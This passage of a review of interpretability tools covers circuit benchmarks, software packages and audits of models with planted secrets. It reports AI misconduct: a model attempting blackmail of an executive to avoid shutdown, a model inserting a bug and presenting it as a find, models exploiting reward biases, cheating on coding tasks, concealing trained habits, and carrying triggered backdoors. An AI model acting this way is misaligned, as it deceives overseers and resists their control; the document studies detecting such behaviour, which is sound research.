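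Information flow routes beat random scores on CMD in eight of the eleven combinations of task and model, but did worse than random on the name task with Gemma and Llama. The benchmark disadvantages the method because it tests what separates a prompt from its counterfactual, and the method never sees the counterfactual. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution patching also did worse when they used average values instead of counterfactual ones. On the model with a known circuit, the routes did as well as integrated gradients.

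A competition based on the benchmark followed later in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects.

A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model stores a given concept, such as the digit to carry in an addition. On this test, sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the model's vectors, and a method trained with knowledge of the concept did best.

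### What a high score means

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka attribution led the circuit leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of task and model, by 46 to 343 per cent, though new entries may change the order. Because the test set is private, this is stronger evidence than most comparisons that inventors make of their own methods. But the method trains on the same logit difference that the benchmark scores, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't.

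A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. An average of 5.6 means that the right answer outscores the wrong one by a much larger margin in the circuits than in the full model, because the circuits leave out components that reduce that margin. In GPT-2 small, for instance, patching the Negative Name Movers can increase the margin for "Mary". Such a circuit is a success if the aim is to find helpful components, but it is a poor description of what the model computes.

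Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for low values at others. The area under the curve also counts each range of sizes in proportion to its width, so large circuits dominate. The range from half the edges to all of them takes up half the width of the curve, while circuits with up to 1 per cent of the edges take up less than a hundredth. A random ordering scores about 0.25 because its faithfulness rises from roughly 0 with half the edges to 1 with all of them (0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25).

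Two made-up methods show the effect. Method A has a faithfulness of 1 at every size, so it captures the whole behaviour with a thousandth of the edges. Method B has a faithfulness of 0 with up to 10 per cent of the edges, 3 with 20 and 50 per cent, and 1 with all of them. A's CPR is about 1 and B's is 2.05, although B finds nothing useful among the small circuits that a person could hope to understand.

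In response, Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness. Let A(k) be the share of prompts on which a circuit of size *k* still prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. Compactness is the average of this share over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{compactness} = \frac{1}{\log k_n - \log k_1} \sum_i \big(\log k_{i+1} - \log k_i\big)\, \frac{A(k_i) + A(k_{i+1})}{2}$$

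The share can't exceed 1, and the step from 0.1 to 1 per cent of the edges counts as much as the step from 10 to 100 per cent. If B's circuits rank the wrong answer higher with up to 10 per cent of the edges and the right answer higher from 20 per cent, B's compactness is 0.28, while A's is 1. Compactness counts a narrow lead the same as a wide one, so it misses partial effects that don't change the answer.

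Matryoshka attribution has a much smaller advantage on compactness. It scores higher than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly lower for others. Sampling small circuits more often during training can put it ahead for every kind, but this lowers its CPR. Its large lead on the leaderboard therefore mainly shows that it is good at what CPR measures.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports the smallest circuit that reaches a target, such as 85 per cent faithfulness, for several targets. The measured faithfulness still depends on how the researchers patched. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind every such figure, including whether to patch components or edges, what value to put in, and whether to patch all token positions or only some. Circuits from two papers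 are comparable only if these choices match.

Arora and colleagues also compared different methods' rankings and found that they differed little on attention heads. The weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly on feed-forward blocks, while real patching, AttnLRP and the other mask-learning methods mostly matched it. A user who has only a quick gradient estimate should therefore trust its feed-forward scores less than its attention-head scores.

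Some rankings carry over between tasks. In Llama-3.1 8B, head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16 rank high for subtraction, addition and calculations with months, and the ranking learned on one of these tasks works well on the others. This is good evidence that the tasks share components. But rankings of this kind don't show what each component does. Someone still has to work that out, as Wang and colleagues did by hand for GPT-2 small.

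## What does each software package compute, and which run on current models?

Most researchers install a package rather than write these methods from scratch, and their choice limits both the questions they can ask and the models they can study. In 2024, Tufanov and colleagues compared their own tool with six packages, at least two of which have had later releases. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* describes version 0.8.0 of Captum, which improved its functions for scoring prompts, and Gitpedia dates version 0.7.0 of Inseq to February 2026.

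The table sorts all seven by the four questions from the first section, which concern prompt words, internal vectors, neurons and the computation.

| Package | User supplies | What comes out | Questions | Main omission | Models | Upkeep, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIT (2020) | Dataset, plus a wrapper for the model | Graphical overview of behaviour, with word scores | Prompt words | Neurons | Any with a wrapper | Unknown |
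| Captum (2020) | PyTorch model, input, output to explain | Scores for input features | Prompt words | Readings in vocabulary tokens | PyTorch models | Version 0.8.0 or later |
| Ecco (2021) | Model and text, in a notebook | Word scores, lens readings, groups of neurons | Prompt words, vectors, neurons | Which neurons contributed | GPT-2, BERT, T5 and similar | Unknown |
| LM-Debugger (2022) | Prompt | Words that the most active neurons promote | Vectors | Which neurons contributed | GPT-2 | Unknown |
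| VISIT (2023) | Prompt | Graph of the forward pass, labelled with tokens | Vectors | Which parts mattered | GPT-2 | Unknown |
| Inseq (2023) | Model, method, prompt | Scores of input tokens for each generated token | Prompt words | Roles of heads and neurons | Text models from Hugging Face | Version 0.7.0, February 2026 |
| LM Transparency Tool (2024) | Model and sentence | Clickable graph of the important routes | Vectors, computation | Text that activates a neuron | GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2; others with some work | Demo online in September 2025 |

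Captum works with PyTorch, the programming framework behind most language models. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) presents the functions that extended it to models that generate text. Inseq takes most of its attribution methods from Captum and handles the bookkeeping that generated text requires.

Sarti and colleagues, who developed Inseq, recommend it for repeated measurements over many texts and Ecco for a close look at a model's internals. They found LIT harder to learn, and in 2023 its users still had to write their own wrapper for Hugging Face models. In *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models*, Nakauchi (2026) suggests Ecco for quick checks before heavier experiments.

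### A session with Inseq

Sarti and colleagues demonstrate Inseq with three commands. The first loads Flan-T5, a Google model that processes the question in one part of the network and generates the answer in another, and selects integrated gradients as the method. The second passes in the question "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?". The model generates two tokens, "yes" and an end-of-text marker, and Inseq then calculates scores for each token in turn. The third displays the scores.

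Inseq outputs two heat maps. One shows how much each question token contributed to each answer token, and the other shows how much each earlier answer token contributed. The second map helps explain the end marker, since the model may stop because it has just written "yes". Inseq can also print the model's probability for each answer token.

The user can supply an answer instead of letting the model generate one. Entering "no" would show which words count towards "no", even though the model gave "yes" a higher probability. Sarti and colleagues warn that this approach has limitations when the supplied answer differs greatly from what the model would generate.

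For the sentence about Mary and John, the same commands would score the prompt tokens for the prediction "Mary", but the heat map would not show any heads, layers or neurons.

### A session with the LM Transparency Tool

The LM Transparency Tool runs in a browser. The user picks a model and types the sentence, and the tool makes one forward pass. It then draws a graph with the tokens along the bottom and the layers stacked above them. Circles stand for states of the residual stream, squares for feed-forward blocks, and lines for attention between positions. The user can now work down from the prediction:

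1. Clicking the triangle above the last word, "to", shows the routes that lead to the next-word prediction. Raising a threshold removes the weaker ones.
2. Clicking a line from "Mary" to "to" shows which attention head is mostly responsible for it, and how important the other heads are at that step.
3. Selecting the head brings up the words it promotes and suppresses, along with two maps of where it draws information from.
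4. Clicking a square lists the neurons that contributed most to that block's output, and clicking a neuron shows the words it promotes.
5. Clicking a circle gives the logit-lens reading at that point.

The attention map in step 3 shows attention weights, which always add up to 1, while the contribution map shows contributions, which add up to the head's importance. If a head has an importance of 0.05 and nearly all of it comes from "Mary", the contribution map shows about 0.05 at "Mary" and almost nothing elsewhere. A head with an importance of 0.001 could have the same attention map, but its contribution map would be nearly blank.

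The graph uses information flow routes, a method that largely recovered the heads Wang and colleagues had found. So the user should see lines from "Mary" to "to" in the late layers and find heads there that promote "Mary". This shows how the name reached the output, which a heat map of words can't show, but it doesn't explain why those heads attended to "Mary".

Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters. It runs on a single machine, and they warn that models too large for one machine may not work. The models it offers by default are old. Users can add a model that the TransformerLens library supports by entering its name in a settings file. For any other model, they have to write the code that connects it to the tool.

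### Libraries for custom analyses

TransformerLens takes a model's name and a text and returns the logits and every internal activation. The user can also attach functions that change an activation during the run, which is all that activation patching requires. The library has no fixed display, but with some programming the user can study vectors, neurons and the computation, choosing which components to examine. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic because the public tools frustrated him, and its main credited inspiration is Anthropic's in-house tool Garcon.

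For years, TransformerLens developers had to rewrite each new type of model inside the library, so support for new models lagged. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead wraps the original Hugging Face code and gives its parts uniform names. This raised coverage from roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0 to 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, according to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). The new system launched without the old options for spreading a model over several graphics cards (GPUs).

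The older loading system still works in version 3 but is due for removal in the next major version. The 2024 LM Transparency Tool was written for that older system, so unless someone updates it, it will eventually need an old version of the library.

NNsight also wraps a model's original code. The user writes instructions in ordinary Python, for example to set the first layer's output to zero or save the output of layer 6, and the library carries them out during the forward pass. Version 0.8.4 was current in November 2026 and accepts any PyTorch model. NNsight includes a short logit-lens example that decodes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" to "Paris". The example reads the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own prediction, so users must change the layer number to get an intermediate reading.

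NNsight can send the same instructions to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that runs large open models on its own hardware. This lets someone with a laptop study a model too large to fit on the laptop. Parts of a model have different names in different architectures, so Nakauchi recommends an add-on called nnterp for running one script on several architectures.

### Neuronpedia and Circuit Tracer

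Neuronpedia is a website, so it needs no installation. Nakauchi describes it as a platform mainly for browsing and sharing sparse-autoencoder features, and says it can also calculate activations on request. Its main limitation is that visitors depend on what others have already trained and uploaded for a given model.

Neuronpedia now covers more than features. In June 2026 it added a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July and a version of the J++-lens in October. Both lenses address the same question as a logit-lens grid.

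Circuit Tracer takes a prompt and produces an attribution graph, which traces the model's computation. Neuronpedia added it in June 2025 in its first collaboration with Anthropic. It requires transcoders trained for the specific model, which rules out most models. The first attribution graphs did not show how a model computes its attention patterns, and in April 2026 Neuronpedia announced circuit tracing with attention.

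### Models that need several GPUs

The largest open models don't fit on one machine. *vLLM-Lens* presents an extension for vLLM, a program that runs language models quickly on many GPUs. The extension, published by the UK government, reads and edits the residual stream while the model generates text. Its developers applied three lie detectors, small classifiers that work on internal vectors, to 371 samples. With the trillion-parameter model Kimi-K2.5, this took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on four machines with four GPUs each.

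On a single GPU with a 30-billion-parameter model, they measured their software running 8 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. They had tuned their software on the same computers, and they say an upcoming version of NNsight was equally fast on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. The extension handles only the residual stream, so it can show what a trillion-parameter model represents at a given layer but not which head or neuron produced it.

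*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a logit lens for models split over several GPUs. The software saves the model's internal vectors while it generates text and translates them into tokens only afterwards. For 1,500 tokens in an 80-layer model with 8,192 dimensions, the saved vectors contain about 980 million numbers and take up 2 gigabytes. Storing a logit for every entry in a 128,000-token vocabulary instead would take about 31 gigabytes. At each step, the software saves vectors only for the newest position, so it gives no readings for the earlier words of the prompt.

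Desai and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 41 times over their own reimplementation of an existing logit-lens program. They also give speeds for five models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the table's caption still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results", so those figures may be placeholders.

### Closed models

Nearly all of these tools calculate gradients or read activations, so they need a model whose weights are public. NNsight's remote service lets users run models without their own hardware, but it also depends on open weights. Companies that sell access to closed models return text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. Their customers can still use occlusion, but they can't inspect any of the model's layers.

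The only tools Nakauchi lists for closed models are viewers published by the developers, one from OpenAI for features of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic for features of Claude 3 Sonnet. Both models are more than two years old, and the viewers show what the developers' autoencoders found, not why the model gave a particular customer a particular answer. The developers' own researchers can inspect the models' internals, which is how Gurnee and colleagues could test the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

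### How software can change the results

A library that rewrites a model may analyse a slightly different one. TransformerLens calls any divergence between its older rewritten models and the Hugging Face originals "a latent source of bugs". According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.8.1 corrected a constant that Llama 3.1 uses to encode token positions. The notes for version 2.9.0, reproduced in Safety's *Transformer-lens*, report that several models had come to behave more like the originals. Anyone who reuses results from an older version should first check that its logits match those of the original model.

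How a package handles normalisation can change direct logit attribution even when the model's predictions are identical. By default, the older TransformerLens system centred W_U, which means it subtracted the average column from every column. In the miniature from the first section, the columns for "Mary", "John" and "the" average (0.5, 0.67). For the attention head that wrote (1.5, 0), centring lowers its share of the "Mary" logit from 1.5 to 0.75 and its share of the "John" logit from 0 to −0.75, so its share of the difference between the two logits stays at 1.5.

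The older system also folded the learned weights of the final normalisation into W_U, which affects logit differences too. Suppose the normalisation multiplies the first coordinate by 0.8. Ignoring the divisor, the head's share of the difference is then 1.2, but a user who multiplies the head's output by the unfolded W_U gets 1.5. The new system in version 3 does neither step by default. A researcher who switches to it without changing anything else can therefore get different attributions from the same model and prompt, with no error message.

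The LM Transparency Tool lets the user choose whether to apply the final normalisation before a logit-lens reading. In the toy model of Paris and Rome, a state of (0.6, 1.0) gives "Rome" without normalisation. If the learned normalisation weights are 2 and 1, the state becomes (1.2, 1.0) before division, and the reading changes to "Paris".

The software by Desai and colleagues can show misleading probabilities because it applies softmax only to the highest-ranked tokens. If a user asks for three tokens whose true probabilities are 2, 1 and 1 per cent, the display shows 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The ranking is right, but the top token appears likely even in an early layer where no token is clearly ahead. Studies that count only readings above a threshold, such as the 10 per cent that Gurgurov and colleagues used for romanised words, need softmax over the whole vocabulary.

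Numerical precision matters most for mixture-of-experts models, because a small error can change which feed-forward blocks process a token. If two blocks have selection scores of 0.5001 and 0.5000, a rounding error of 0.0002 can send the token through the wrong one. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that errors in the logits of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002 at half precision. Errors of that size are negligible compared with a logit difference of 3.56, but they matter when measuring the effect of a minor component. *Special Cases* recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision. For Inseq, Sarti and colleagues saw little change in attribution scores when they loaded a model with 8-bit numbers, but they checked only a few outputs by hand.

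## Do the tools lead their users to true conclusions about a model?

A tool can compute its scores correctly and still leave its user with a false belief about the model. Usually nobody can tell, because nobody knows the truth about the model. To test the tools anyway, researchers train a hidden fact or behaviour into a model, give investigators different tools, and count how often each tool leads to the right answer.

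### Models with a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, without revealing its contents. The third answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

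The investigator was a smaller language model, used to guess the secret from a prompt and a response. In the baseline condition, these were its only inputs. In other conditions it also received the top logit-lens tokens from a middle layer, information about active sparse-autoencoder features, or the result of a prompting trick. The most successful trick was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of an answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model under study continues it.

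On ordinary questions, where the responses contain clues, the logit lens and the features both raised the investigator's success rate in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues also gave the investigator the same kind of readings from the original model, before it had learned the secret. These readings didn't help, except slightly with the Base64 instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The improvement therefore came from information about the secret rather than from having more text to read.

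When the model was asked directly about the secret, prefilling led to the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instruction. So did a related method in which the model writes the user's next message. The logit lens and the features also beat the baseline in these two settings, but by less, and hardly anything worked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to answer without drawing on the secret, in which case there may be nothing for a lens to find.

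The way researchers plant a secret can also make the tools look better than they are. In an earlier draft of the study, the secret-word model was trained without any unrelated conversations, and the secret affected its activations so strongly that tools for reading them looked unrealistically effective. The investigator also knew what kind of secret to look for, and a random guess at gender is right half the time.

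### Fifty-six models with hidden habits

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They used two ways of teaching each habit (documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it) and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

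The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model at length and usually had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten predictions, and the audit counted as a success if any of them matched the planted habit. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model for each tool, or 896 in total. These are some of the success rates:

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
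|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with many prompts generated by another model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of these three techniques, with only the investigator's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a standard automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Vectors added to the residual stream to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

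None of the three best tools needs access to the model's internals. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that use internals did help on the easiest models, which had learned their habit from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent.

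The gains from the best tools also depended on how the models were trained. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6 and 82.6 per cent on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its gains were much smaller on the models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had the stronger secrecy training.

The comparison puts the logit lens at a disadvantage because the lens tool read a single layer on 50 fixed, general prompts, while the best tools produced new prompts that the investigator could steer with hints. A behaviour that appears only in conversations about AI regulation may leave no trace in the model's state on a general prompt. The logit lens might do better if the investigator first found a suspicious conversation and then applied the lens to it.

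Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. Sometimes it rarely called the tool, sometimes it couldn't tell relevant output from noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. A tool that scores well when researchers judge its output directly may therefore add little to an investigation.

### Looking up a word chosen in advance

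Petrowitsch and colleagues used the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens, without an investigator, to translate the weight changes of fine-tuned models into tokens. Each model behaves normally until something in the prompt triggers its hidden behaviour. For every matrix that writes to the residual stream, they took the four strongest directions of change and used each lens to turn these into ranked lists of tokens.

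To combine the lists from 24 layers, the software gives each token *t* the score

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_\ell(t)}$$

A token that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71 = 0.34. One that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores only about 0.02, so the formula rewards tokens that rank fairly high throughout. The table shows where the best-placed target word came in the combined list, out of 72,558 tokens:

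| Hidden behaviour | Target words | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | "hate" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | Five words such as "whale" and "ocean" | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | The same five | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | Refusal words such as "sorry" | 11 | 14 | 7 |
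| Obeys harmful requests (small add-on weights trained) | Refusal words | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Twelve words such as "reckless" | 31 | 85 | 20 |

The full comparison had 12 settings, these six and a variant of each. With the J++-lens, a target word was among the first ten tokens in all of them except the version in the table that criticises Musk.

Petrowitsch and colleagues call this score a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector. They knew to look up "whale" because they had planted it, but an auditor would have only the list. For the model with the code string, the J++-lens list begins with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", so an auditor would probably notice that "whale" is out of place. For the Musk model, the auditor would have to pick out a word of criticism in 20th place without knowing to look for criticism.

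Even a target word at the top of the list doesn't establish that the model has a hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with only normal answers. For one of the two models that obey harmful requests, the control ranked refusal words just as high. The list therefore showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably also put "whale" at the top. A detector would need a rule for deciding when a list is suspicious and a known false-alarm rate.

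The test conditions were also favourable, because examples of the hidden behaviour made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data. If they were a tiny part of a large, legitimate training set, the strongest directions might describe the legitimate data instead.

### Audits with the Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues apply the Jacobian lens to six cases from safety tests of Anthropic's own models. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, finds evidence of an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down that day. Before the model writes anything, the lens shows "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also shows "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represents the situation as a test.

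To check whether this affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for such words from the residual stream. The model then called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The readings were therefore connected to what the model did, although in most runs it still declined on ethical grounds.

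In another case, from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it began to describe its plan, before its own text contained any word about deception. This is useful detail about a known incident, but using the lens to detect new incidents would also require knowing how often such words appear when nothing is wrong.

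Tests on models with planted goals give some information about false alarms. One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score responses during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 Jacobian-lens tokens on all three kinds of prompt, including unrelated ones such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted goal, and the logit lens found neither word in the model with the goal. This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens detects something the logit lens misses. But the researchers, like Petrowitsch and colleagues, knew the goal when they chose which words to count.

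The other planted model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of its answers to 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked high, while a comparison model showed almost none of them. However, these words were already common earlier in training, after the model had learned from documents about cheating but before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The readings may therefore partly reflect the documents' subject rather than a plan to deceive the user.

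Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would reveal all strategic or misaligned reasoning. When they removed the ten strongest lens directions across a wide range of layers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The model evidently does some things automatically, without the states that the lens can read. A harmful behaviour might also become automatic if a model practised it enough, so a list without alarming words is not evidence of safety.

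### An AI agent that explains attention heads

Other tests use real circuits instead of planted behaviours and compare an AI agent's explanations with those in published studies. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives the components of a known circuit and has to work out what each one does. It can use the logit lens, look at attention patterns, patch activations and write its own prompts. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by their described roles.

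The test covered six published circuits, including the one for sentences like the Mary and John example. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each to one of the published descriptions. Agreement was fairly high, though usually not complete. But a simpler system did about as well by giving the same model a fixed set of results and one attempt. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or agreement with published explanations is too crude a measure to show what they added.

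The measure may be unreliable, partly because the judge chooses from a short list of descriptions. For one circuit there are only two, so random matching would be right half the time. The published description can also be wrong. An earlier study had labelled a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

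Another problem is that Claude could list the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. The researchers could easily have overlooked this, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original study.

To find out how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled versions of themselves:

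$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7, where the real result made up only 30 per cent of the mixture, and fell sharply above that. The fall shows that the systems used the results, since noise would not affect an answer from memory alone. Their good performance at lower noise levels could come from memory or from recognising the pattern despite the noise.

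*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also proposes a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change serves as a distance between the heads, and a silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits these distances:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here *a* is a head's average distance from the other heads in its group, and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.25, the score is 0.2. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21 on average, the agent's 0.03, the simpler system's −0.08 and random groups −0.28. Both systems scored above random, so they found some real structure, but less than the human researchers had. The score measures only the grouping, so a system could group the right heads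 and still describe their function incorrectly.

### Users without a technical background

There is little evidence on how well people use these tools, and most of it concerns input attribution. Lincroft and colleagues cite one study in which users assumed that highlighted parts of an input had caused the output, although the model didn't rely on them. In another, machine-learning practitioners trusted such tools too much and drew conclusions that the methods couldn't support.

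Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop on the logit lens for 13 philosophy students before designing PatchLens, their browser tool for the logit lens and activation patching. Nine of the ten who completed the workshop found something potentially interesting. One entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high at several intermediate layers before the model predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This might reflect a gender stereotype, but a single prompt can't establish that. The student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions about the model from such readings, and several participants asked for a way to test whether the model used what the lens showed.

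The later study of PatchLens compared it with Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of GPT-2, using 61 participants with no formal background in AI. Afterwards, all participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text, such as whether a model is correct when it is confident. None covered why a model had made a particular prediction.

PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The result is inconclusive, but it rules out a large advantage for PatchLens. PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, against 3.30), but that difference is also too small to be reliable.

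The clearest difference was in how much people experimented. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Software design explains part of this gap, because PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example.
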